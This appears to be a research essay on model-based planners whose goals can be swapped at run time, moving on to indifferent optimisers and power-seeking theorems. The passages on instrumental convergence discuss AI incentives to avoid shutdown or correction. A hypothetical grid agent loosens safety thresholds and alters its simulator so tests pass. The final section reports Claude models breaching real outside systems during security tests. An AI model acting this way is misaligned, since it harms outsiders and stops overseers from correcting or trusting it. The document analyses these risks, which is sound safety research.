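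The dynamics model may also fail if a new goal takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained models from TD-MPC and an older method, Dyna-Q, in one room of a four-room world and tested their predictions in the other rooms, where the same rules of movement applied. Errors rose in the new rooms when the models received the agent's overall position and direction, but predictions were much more stable when they received its distances from nearby obstacles. The test did not involve reward, but a planner with a goal in another room would rely on these predictions.

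The theory of value equivalence suggests training on many goals at once, since each goal adds functions that the model has to get right. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes ScaleZero, a MuZero-like agent that learned 26 Atari games together. Its mean score was higher than that of 26 specialised agents, but its median was lower, mainly because it did poorly on a few difficult or unusual games. Newt, a successor to TD-MPC2, learns hundreds of tasks with a single model and takes a description of the task in words, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Such agents can serve many goals, but they have trained on those goals. MuZero scored 17.7 per cent on unseen tasks after training on 45 others, which is a reason not to assume that such agents could accept any new goal.

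Developers can also stop the reward from shaping the model at all, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) does with several versions of Dreamer. However, *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) found that models trained only to predict can drop an unpredictable feature even when it determines the reward, while a model that also learned from reward kept it.

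### Replacing the reward directly

*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to swapping only the goal. It modifies DreamerV3, an agent that learns its model partly by reconstructing images and partly by predicting rewards. The modified model estimates a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, and computes the reward from those alone. If the goal is to reach a particular square, the predicted reward is the probability that the agent is in the right column times the probability that it is in the right row. To change the goal, a person enters different coordinates.

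The agents trained on a single goal in each of five environments. In four, the goal was to reach the centre of the top-right room, and the researchers then moved the goal to the bottom-left room. The fifth was Sokoban, where they moved the targets for the boxes. A tree search used the learned model to plan for the new goal, with 256 expansions per step and no learned value function to guide it.

Across 15 test tasks, the search succeeded 75.6 per cent of the time when the model was trained with labels for the named properties in every state, and 69.6 per cent when only some states were labelled. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded 79.3 per cent of the time, so the learned model was almost as useful for the new goal as the true dynamics. Most of the failures seem to come from the search, which did poorly when the goal was far away. In the larger of two 3D worlds, the fully labelled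 model solved the nearest task in eight of nine attempts, the next in one of nine and the farthest in none. The sample is small, but the pattern fits Millidge's view that a replaceable goal is possible but takes a lot of computation.

Tamassia and colleagues also trained a new policy and value function for each new goal entirely inside the learned model. With full labels, the agents adapted almost immediately in all five environments. Ordinary DreamerV3 had to learn a new reward predictor from relabelled recordings, and it nearly always failed. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the new design's advantage, because DreamerV3 hadn't reliably learned the original task in two environments. However, a version of the new model without labels, which also used relabelled recordings, adapted in four of the five.

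The labelled models can accept a new goal only if it depends on properties that people chose and labelled before training. A model with labels for position couldn't directly accept a goal about colour, even if its internal state recorded the colour of every object.

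## Giving a new goal to a model trained without reward

Developers can avoid MuZero's dependence on its training reward by training a model without rewards. The model learns only to predict the result of each action, and someone first gives the system a goal when they ask it for a plan after training. This is the part of LeCun's safety design that researchers have already implemented, and he co-authored two of the main studies.

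### Planning towards a picture

An encoder network turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor network estimates the next embedding from the current one and an action. To set a goal, a user supplies an image of the desired outcome, and the same encoder turns it into a goal embedding z_g. The planner tries out action sequences in the predictor and scores each one by how far its last predicted embedding, ẑ_H, is from the goal:

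cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the goal is (3, 1). A plan that ends at (2, 1) has a cost of 1 and a plan that ends at (0, 1) has a cost of 9, so the planner chooses the first. Researchers call this planning in a latent space, the space of possible embeddings. To change the goal, the user supplies another picture or writes another cost formula, without changing the encoder or predictor.

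Without a reward, training needs another way to stop the encoder from giving every image the same embedding. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) adds one training term that pushes the embeddings to spread out in a bell curve in every direction. The model represents each image with 192 numbers and trains in a few hours on a single graphics processor.

*LeWorldModel* reports results on Push-T, a common benchmark in which an agent, drawn as a dot, pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts. DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image network as its encoder and trains only the predictor, succeeded in 92 per cent. According to the *LeWorldModel* project page, planning takes about one second with LeWorldModel and 47 seconds with DINO-WM.

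The 96 per cent success rate was achieved by planning with the cross-entropy method. Success fell to 26 per cent with plain gradient descent on the cost and was 84 per cent with a more sophisticated gradient method. The choice of search therefore matters even when the model and the goal stay the same, which is relevant to LeCun's design because it relies on gradients.

None of these tests involved a new task. Maes and colleagues took each goal from a recorded run, 25 steps after the starting point, so the planner only had to reach a state that the recorded agent had already reached.

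Even an embedding trained without reward can omit information that a later goal needs. Maes and colleagues trained small networks to read physical quantities from the embeddings of a robot arm moving a cube. The networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.999 with the cube's true position, but only 0.16 with its true rotation about the vertical axis. A picture of a rotated cube would be a poor way to give this planner a goal. Goals that involve colour may also be a problem. The model's prediction error rose sharply when an object in a video suddenly jumped elsewhere, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when the object changed colour.

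When the researchers also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct its images, which forced it to keep more detail, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96 to 86 per cent. This fits Millidge's claim that information kept for other goals can interfere with the current one.

### Reversing the sign of the cost

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of changing the goal of a finished planner. It compares six methods that learn from recorded movements without rewards, using 23 datasets. One method, PLDM, plans in a latent space. The other five train a policy in advance. Four of these policies take a target state as input, and the fifth, HILP, learns to move in any chosen direction through its own latent space.

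In the main test, a dot had to get from one room to a random point in another through a single door. PLDM chose its moves by minimising the distance to the goal, added up over every step of the plan:

cost = Σ ‖ẑ_t − z_g‖

The researchers then changed the task without retraining the model. A second agent chased the dot along the shortest path, and the dot had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. At each step they gave PLDM the pursuer's position as its "goal" and reversed the sign of the cost, so the planner looked for actions that took the dot as far from the pursuer as possible.

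The researchers also reversed HILP, by sending it in the opposite direction, but PLDM evaded the pursuer better. The other four methods could not be used for the task because they accept only a destination as input.

This is an almost pure case of run-time separation, since the only change to the planner was a minus sign. It is also an easy case, because both goals use the same distance and the world contains only a dot and some walls. The training data helped as well. The dot set off in a random direction in each recorded run, so the data included plenty of movement both towards and away from any given point.

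On the original task, the flexible planner performed worst of the six when the data were good. The table also includes results for data in which no recorded run passed through the door.

| Method | Success with good data | Success when no run used the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

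PLDM was also slow, taking 13.44 seconds per episode against 0.12 seconds for GCIQL, which only has to run its policy. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM scored lower because it uses recordings of good routes only to learn how the world responds.

In a second environment, every method solved at least 97 per cent of tasks when it was trained and tested in a single maze. When the researchers trained each method on as few as five maze layouts and tested it on new ones, only the planner, PLDM, reliably found its way through. A planner that predicts that walls block movement can use that prediction to find a route around any wall, while a stored policy reflects routes through the mazes it has seen.

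Sobal and colleagues warn that all of this took place in simple navigation tasks and may not carry over to physical robots.

### Tree search in a video model

*WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) trains two networks on recordings of a real robot arm. A person steered the arm for about four hours, pushing objects with no particular aim. One network predicts the next camera image, and the other suggests actions like those in the recordings.

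The planner is a Monte Carlo tree search in which each node is a predicted image and each branch is a short sequence of suggested actions. It evaluates a new node without a value network, by simulating several longer sequences from it and recording the highest total reward among them. Like MuZero's policy prior, the suggestions keep the search close to familiar behaviour, but they don't favour one goal because they come from aimless play. They still limit the planner to outcomes it can reach by combining moves from the recordings.

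The researchers gave the arm a new task by changing the reward. The new reward compared the predicted image with a goal image after hiding everything except the objects a user had selected. When the user selected three cubes, the planner arranged all three. When the user selected only one, the planner planned to move that cube, sometimes by pushing another cube into it. The researchers show example plans made with the new reward but give no success rates.

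They do give success rates for Push-T, where they compared the planner with two policies that imitate human demonstrations. The columns show how close the block had to come to the target to count as a success.

| Method | 2.5 cm | 5 cm | 7.5 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, reward learned from video | 69% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Planner, reward from measured position | 52% | 81% | 86% | 91% |
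| Imitation (diffusion policy) | 49% | 70% | 83% | 88% |
| Imitation (ACT) | 32% | 54% | 57% | 60% |

The planner did better than the imitation policies, even though they had trained on demonstrations of this exact task and its world model had trained only on play. (The reward in the top row came from videos of the same demonstrations.) The result is a good sign that a planner's goal can be replaced.

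Khorrambakht and colleagues ran this comparison inside the learned video model. This probably favours the planner, because its search can exploit the model's errors, while an imitation policy does no such search. They also show the real arm following plans from three starting positions, with a controller correcting deviations. Each plan took a little under five minutes to compute on average.

### When the recordings had a goal

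Data without rewards can still reflect a goal. The dot in the two rooms wandered and the robot arm played, but many robotics datasets record an expert doing one job well. *AnyGoal* tests what happens when a planner trained on such data is given a different job.

The benchmark adds eight new tasks to four standard environments. The tasks combine familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar ways. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent must go to a corner without touching the block. The expert had visited every part of the board and moved in every direction, but when it was far from the block, it had nearly always moved towards it.

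The planner receives a picture of a state 25 steps ahead and has 50 steps to reach it, as in the tests by Maes and colleagues. The table gives success rates for two of the environments. The last column is for a model that receives the true positions and angles instead of images.

| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Sensorimotor model | Model given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7% | 74.0% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
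| Avoid the block | 27.3% | 11.3% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Stack the block across the target | 46.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 70.7% |
| Push the block away from the target | 56.7% | 42.0% | 50.7% | 81.3% |
| Insert a peg (training task) | 26.7% | 35.3% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| Move around without touching the peg | 28.0% | 37.3% | 74.0% | 92.0% |
| Pull the peg out | 6.0% | 11.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |

The task in the second row, moving a dot across an empty part of the board, is easier than pushing a block, and the model with the true state always succeeded. But LeWorldModel failed nearly three times in four, and DINO-WM nearly nine times in ten. Two models that generate images instead of embeddings never succeeded, though they had also been weak on Push-T.

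The collapse didn't occur on every new task. In the peg environment, all four models in the table scored at least as well on avoiding contact as on the training task, but every task that required a new kind of contact lowered all four scores. Part of that drop may be because those tasks are harder. *AnyGoal* doesn't rule this out, because it trains no model on the new tasks to show how well one could do.

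### How a model can learn the expert's habits

A model trained on expert runs can predict them perfectly without learning what actions do. Suppose the expert moves along a line towards a block at position 10, always taking the action +1. The runs contain transitions such as "at 3, action +1, now at 4". One model learns that the next position is the current position plus the action, while another learns that it is always one higher than the current position. Neither makes errors on the expert runs.

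Suppose the new goal is to reach position 0. The first model predicts that the action −1 leads from 3 to 2. The second predicts 4 whatever the action, so the planner has no basis for choosing between plans of the same length. *AnyGoal* states the general result that if the expert's policy π determines the action in every state, a predictor that always returns the outcome of π(s) has zero training error even though it ignores the action it receives.

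A few random actions in the data would reveal the second model's error, but they might add little to its average. If the expert had moved backwards once in 50 steps, the model's error on that step would be 2, but its average squared error would be only 4/50, or 0.08. Training might reduce other errors instead. Zhu describes a policy and a dynamics model as two conditional predictions that both follow from the joint distribution of actions and observations. A network can easily learn a mixture of the two when all the data comes from an expert.

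The benchmark's researchers looked for this in a real network, LeWorldModel. They held the state fixed, varied the action and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less in states where the goal most constrained the expert's behaviour. We would expect this if the model had partly learned the expert's habits, although a prediction that changes little isn't necessarily wrong.

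This can't be the whole explanation for Avoid-T. The model given the true state was trained on the same expert runs, with the same type of predictor as LeWorldModel, and scored 100 per cent, so the recordings contained enough information to learn how the dot moves. At least part of the failure must come from the encoder, which had to encode images with unfamiliar arrangements of dot and block.

One possible remedy comes from the sensorimotor model. It has the same kind of encoder and predictor as LeWorldModel, but its training also requires a network to infer the action taken between two successive embeddings, so the embeddings have to record what the action changed. PLDM's training includes a similar requirement. The comparison with LeWorldModel isn't perfectly controlled, because the sensorimotor model sees one past image instead of three, and a series of images may reveal where the expert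 was heading.

The remedy does not work for contact either. The sensorimotor model scored lowest of the four on stacking. In open space, a step to the left has much the same effect wherever the block is, so a model can learn the effect in one place and use it in another. When the agent touches the block, the effect depends on the point of contact, the block's angle and the direction of the push, and a new goal can require combinations that the model has never seen. For the model with the true state, short-term prediction error was 1.2 times its Push-T level in the avoidance task and 476 times that level in the stacking task, though the Push-T level was very low.

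### Preparing for many rewards in advance

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, a system has to act well under a new reward without further learning. It can do this by using stored predictions about many policies instead of running a new search for each goal.

One version, called successor features, assumes that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of known features φ of the state:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s) = w·φ(s)

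For each of several policies π, the system learns how much of each feature it will collect, with the usual discounting, if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards:

ψ_π(s,a) = average of [φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the current state. For any reward in the family, the value of action a in state s under policy π is w·ψ_π(s,a). A user changes the goal by changing the weights w, and the system takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies.

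For example, the robot can push a block into a tray or paint it red, with γ = 0.9. The first feature is 1 when the block is in the tray, and the second is 1 when it is red. The robot has two stored policies, one that pushes the block and one that paints it, and each then stops. For a blue block on the table, the discounted feature totals are (9, 0) for pushing and (0, 9) for painting. If the goal is a red block, the weights w are (0, 1), so painting scores 9, pushing scores 0, and the robot paints.

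The system can do better than any of its stored policies. If the new goal rewards both features equally, each policy on its own earns 9. But if the robot pushes first and then compares its options again, stopping is worth 10 and painting is worth 19, so it paints. Its total is 0.9 × 19, or 17.1, the best possible.

The method fails when no weighted sum of the features matches the reward. Suppose the robot should sort blocks, with blue ones in the tray and red ones on the table, and the two features are "red" and "in the tray". No pair of weights describes this goal. If all four combinations of colour and place are equally common in the data, the closest fit gives each feature a weight of 1/3. A correctly sorted block then scores 1/3, while a red block in the tray scores 2/3 when it should score 0. The robot would correctly push a blue block into the tray, but then paint it red. A third feature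 for "red and in the tray" would solve the problem, but the system needs it before training.

Forward-backward representations learn the features instead. Let M(s,a,s′) be the discounted number of future visits to state s′ after action a in state s. The value of an action is the sum of M(s,a,s′)·r(s′) over all states s′. Two networks, F and B, each return d numbers and together approximate the visits:

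M(s,a,s′) ≈ [F(s,a,z)·B(s′)] ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data, and z is a list of d numbers that selects a policy. Given a new reward, the system averages r(s)B(s) over the recorded states and uses the result as z. Substituting the approximation into the sum gives

Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z)·z

The system then takes the action with the highest Q. Setting a new goal requires only an average, with no search through future actions.

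This speed comes from compression. In a world with 10,000 states, a reward function is 10,000 numbers. If d is 100, z has only 100 numbers, so many different rewards produce the same z and therefore the same behaviour. The predicted visits also come from recorded data, so they may be wrong for states that rarely appear in that data.

A change in the world also causes problems, because one new wall can alter the number of visits to states far away. HILP, another zero-shot method, fit this pattern in the experiments of Sobal and colleagues, where it was perfect in the two rooms but did poorly in new mazes. Preparing in advance works very well for the goals and the world that the preparation covers, while a planner can adapt to more but has to spend computation on a search each time.

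### Putting values back into the latent space

Some researchers want to combine the two approaches, because plain distance between embeddings can mislead a planner. Suppose an agent and its goal are 2 pixels apart on opposite sides of a wall, and the route through the door takes 60 steps. If distances between embeddings roughly match distances on the board, a planner that looks 10 steps ahead will move up to the wall and stay there, because every route to the door at first increases the distance to the goal.

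A better measure of distance would be the number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. The negative of that number is the value function for reaching the second state as quickly as possible. If developers train the encoder so that distances between embeddings approximate the number of steps, even a short plan towards the door reduces the cost. HILP's latent space has this property, and Sobal and colleagues think that is why HILP could travel between the two rooms even though no recorded run had done so. Researchers have also begun to shape planners' latent spaces this way, which improves planning on simple control tasks.

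The number of steps between two states can depend on the direction, since knocking a box off a shelf takes fewer steps than putting it back. An ordinary distance is the same both ways, so some designs use one that can differ by direction.

A model with values of this kind can still be given different destinations, because the values cover travel between any two states. But they favour goals like "get there quickly". If the goal is to save energy or keep away from people, the number of steps is again the wrong measure.

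*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) puts information about rewards back more directly. It starts with a large video model whose encoder had learned only to reconstruct images. It rearranges the encoder's embeddings into four groups, according to whether their contents respond to the agent's actions and whether they help predict the reward, and then trains the dynamics model further on the new embeddings.

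Planning scores on ten familiar tasks improved from 0.175 to 0.199, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. On six variants with a new background, object or maze layout, scores improved from 0.246 to 0.307. In four new environments, neither version did meaningfully better than random actions.

These gains are small, and the method gives up part of the advantage of reward-free training. Jha and colleagues used reward-labeled recordings from 200 tasks, so what counts as relevant in their model depends on the rewards in those tasks. A detail that mattered in none of those tasks could end up in the groups that the reward predictor doesn't use, even if a later goal depends on it.

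## From a replaceable goal to an indifferent optimiser

If a planner's goal is a picture of a cube in a tray, a plan scores no worse if it also knocks over a cup outside the camera's view. This hardly matters for an arm that pushes cubes around a table, but it could be a serious problem for a planner with more influence over the world.

An indifferent optimiser is a capable planner whose objective gives no weight to anything outside a narrow goal. It sacrifices other things whenever that raises its score, but it isn't hostile to them and otherwise has no reason to affect them.

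An early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares makes this precise. The philosopher David Thorstad describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a critical review of such results. The model's universe consists of regions filled with bits. An agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score adds up the number of 1s in each region, multiplied by that region's weight.

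Suppose people live in one region and the agent's workshop is in another, and each region has 50 ones and 50 zeros. If the workshop has a weight of 1 and the people's region has a weight of 0, the best plan is to transfer all 50 of the people's ones to the workshop, which raises the score from 50 to 100. The best plan is the same if the people's region has a weight of 0.5, because each transfer loses 0.5 and gains 1. At a weight of 2, the agent instead transfers all the workshop's ones to the people's region.

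An agent whose objective gives people some weight can therefore still sacrifice them if using their resources elsewhere would score higher on that objective. Even a high weight helps people only if it applies to something they want.

### The steps of the argument

An indifferent optimiser must meet several conditions at once to do serious damage, and separating the goal from the search satisfies only some of them.

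| What the planner needs | What the separation contributes |
|---|---|
| A world model that covers people, money and machines | Nothing. This comes from the training data |
| A goal that the model can score | Part of it. The slot accepts a new goal, but the model must represent what the goal refers to |
| Search over long horizons | Nothing. Changing the goal makes long searches harder, because the old value function no longer helps |
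| Power to act | Nothing. People grant it, or the planner finds a way to gain it |
| No other terms in the objective | Permission. A developer can leave out every other term, or add as many as they like |

Separating the objective from the search removes the hope that a machine will care about people because it understands them well. The orthogonality thesis also rules out relying on this. But an optimiser can be indifferent without having a goal slot. A network trained from scratch on a narrow reward might end up just as indifferent, with its goal spread through its weights. A goal slot mainly makes this easier, since anyone with access to it can change the goal without training a new system.

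### Objectives that leave things out

A developer may build an indifferent machine unintentionally, by caring about many things and writing down only a few. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this situation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People value L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.

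"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If such an attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources for something in the objective, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because the others are harder to measure.

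Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6 each, for a total of 18. Optimising the incomplete objective can help at first. If all four attributes reach 5, the total is 20, the best possible. But the objective keeps improving after that point. If no attribute can fall below zero, the machine finishes with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the others. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

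The loss can be much larger if the missing attributes can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss has no limit under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns help satisfy the first condition. The result also depends on the attributes competing for resources.

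One remedy in their paper is a machine that holds constant every attribute missing from its objective, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This is difficult because nobody has a complete list of what to hold constant. The other remedy is to keep replacing the objective, which relies on the same goal slot that is part of the danger. In the example, revenue and engagement are the scarcest attributes at the start, so it makes sense to raise them first, and people could change the objective when all four attributes reach 5. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere when they replace the objective.

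How much would an objective have to include for people to leave it in place permanently? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derived a lower limit for objectives that score only outcomes:

bits of information needed ≥ D / p

p is the greatest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specified outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows with the gap between the value people require and the value they would get from a machine that optimised an arbitrary objective. If those values are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective must contain at least 2.3 billion bits (roughly 290 megabytes) of information about what people want.

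Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. The objective would also need to cover millions or billions of outcomes, they suggest, because most would be unattainable. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Developers could forbid both tricks once they discovered them, but they couldn't list every trick in advance.

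The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but the limit stays high only if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That condition seems not to hold for a broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt", which nearly always contains something a capable agent could achieve. Then p is close to 1, and with the same D the limit falls to about 2.3 bits. The danger therefore depends heavily on how well a machine generalises from examples of what people want.

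They also proved that even an objective with very little information can do some good if the agent optimises it gently enough. A penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour keeps the agent close to it, much as tree search with few simulations stays close to its prior. However, a gentle optimiser also achieves less.

### Why many goals favour staying on

A planner is much more dangerous if it prevents people from correcting its objective by replacing it. The worry that it might do so comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. The usual example is self-preservation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* repeats the standard illustration that an agent can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

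Suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. The four end states get independent random utilities from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest utility, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on led to a choice of 99 end states instead of three, it would be best 99 times in 100.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea into a theorem that doesn't need random utilities. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders, and shutdown gets the highest number in only six of them. The paper proves similar results for much more complicated environments, provided the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another.

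They define the power of a state s as the average, over many reward functions R, of how well an agent could do from there:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best return available from s, and subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being there. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, while a state that offers a choice of three permanent end states has a power of 0.75.

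The theorems rest on strong assumptions, namely that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent observes everything and behaves optimally. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so temporary rewards don't count. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they acknowledge that designers don't pick reward functions at random.

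*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. It starts from retargetability, which roughly means that changing a system's objective can change the outcome it brings about. Suppose the values in any objective that leads to shutdown can be rearranged in n ways that each lead to staying on, and no two such objectives share a rearrangement. Then among all the rearrangements of any objective, at least n times as many lead to staying on as to shutdown. In the example with four end states, n is 3, because a developer can swap the value of shutdown with that of any of the other three.

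This covers many imperfect systems, including some that learn by trial and error, but it excludes any system that does the same thing whatever its objective. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early program DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing its reward couldn't get it to any other room. Programs that explore better can leave, so they can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that work for many tasks.

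They argue that a planner's flexibility is directly linked to its tendency to keep options open. The argument doesn't require a goal slot, because they apply retargetability to whole training processes. Retraining AlphaZero for a new goal would count. But a finished planner is also retargetable if its goal can be replaced. If its old value function still controls its choices after the replacement, it is less retargetable, and we can infer less from the theorem about what it will do.

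### Whether counting goals predicts anything

Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics, but he argues that it doesn't support the conclusion that a wide range of capable agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. A theorem about keeping options open doesn't establish that an agent would pursue those options regardless of the consequences.

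He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. Suppose that, in the example with four end states, the designers fix the utility of shutdown at 0.9 and the other three utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. Staying on is then best only 27 per cent of the time. With 99 other end states, however, at least one almost certainly has a utility above 0.9. Designers who want a machine to accept shutdown therefore have to give shutdown a higher utility than anything else the machine could achieve, rather than just a high utility.

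Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 end states and the outside world has three, the same counting argument implies that most goals would lead the agent to enter Dreamland. A defender of the counting argument could say that an agent would value all the dreams about equally, but then counting states no longer shows what most agents would choose. Or the defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to make them harmless.

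The pure counting argument seems hard to defend against this objection. But real goals aren't random assignments of numbers to states, and most of them concern the world outside Dreamland. If the goal is to make paperclips, a running factory helps and Dreamland doesn't, because dreams contain no actual paperclips. The case for avoiding shutdown then depends on what the particular goal requires, not on how many goals there are.

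Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* approaches the question through decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and finds that it is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. In an online discussion, Gallow explains that a bias only means that a choice is more likely than it would be by chance. He also allows for the agent's goals being achieved after its death, as human goals can be.

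He finds no similar bias towards survival. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his conclusion that we should give no better than even odds to the agent choosing to promote its own survival. This differs from the figure of three in four because the two results depend on different assumptions. In the earlier example, a machine that stays on chooses between three end states. If chance decided between them instead, the value of staying on would be the average of three random utilities. When the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average beats the utility of shutdown exactly half the time. The machine's advantage in the earlier example therefore comes from controlling what happens next, and survival matters only as a means to that control.

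Clark replies to Gallow that the argument doesn't need random goals. If a goal takes time to achieve and depends on the agent continuing to work, then shutting the agent down or changing its goal before it finishes makes success less likely. An agent that treats its objective as settled therefore has some incentive to reduce the chance that people will intervene. Clark concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size. The agent may have no way to act on it, or every way of acting on it may hinder the goal more than it helps. An agent that is unsure of its objective can instead have a reason to accept correction, because the people correcting it may know better.

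Thorstad's objections are less damaging to the narrower claim about indifferent optimisers. He finds it plausible, though not novel, that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat people badly, and compares such treatment to the way he grinds coffee beans each morning. He objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to think designers would assign people a low weight. The work on incomplete objectives offers a reason, since well-meaning designers can leave out things that are hard to measure. But it doesn't show that they would leave out something as obvious as human survival.

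He also suggests simple safeguards, such as multiplying each plan's value by the probability that people would judge it not catastrophic. A plan worth 100 with a 1 per cent chance of passing would then score 1, and a plan worth 40 with a 99 per cent chance would score 39.6. This could work well if the probabilities are accurate, but they would be learned estimates, so Byrnes's worry about learned scores applies to them too.

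### Planners and agents that exist now

AlphaZero already satisfies part of the definition, because its objective depends only on the result of the game. Clark quotes a leading AI textbook's warning that a chess machine might blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power, since winning is its only objective. AlphaZero can't plan to do either, because its world model contains only the board and the pieces.

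Agents built on language models are almost the opposite. They contain a great deal of information about people, companies and computer networks, but have no explicit utility function, and researchers disagree about whether trained networks contain separate goals at all. The clearest recent evidence about how narrowly these agents can pursue a task comes from Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests.

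In each test, a model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures, because the models' output repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had shown "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

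Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that the internet might be real, but its behaviour didn't change significantly.

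This looks like indifference, but other results don't fit. When a message stated unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. An agent with no concern for outsiders would have had no reason to stop for their sake. (It might still have stopped if it decided that a real system couldn't be part of the exercise.)

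A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time three turns earlier. This looks more like a model carrying on with what it was already doing than a planner comparing outcomes under a fixed objective.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. The tests ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In simulations designed to provoke similar behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. Those rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke harm, and any model that believed it was in a simulation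 was correct. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents independently.

The incidents are therefore weak evidence for an indifferent optimiser in the strict sense, but better evidence that a system with broad knowledge can cause harm while pursuing a narrow task, even if nobody gave it a narrow utility function.

### Who would build a broad planner with a narrow goal

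A company with one narrow goal has little reason to build a broad planner. If it wants to schedule deliveries, a specialised system will usually be cheaper or perform better, as Millidge's argument suggests. The specialised system's model also doesn't have to include anything that would help the system resist its owners.

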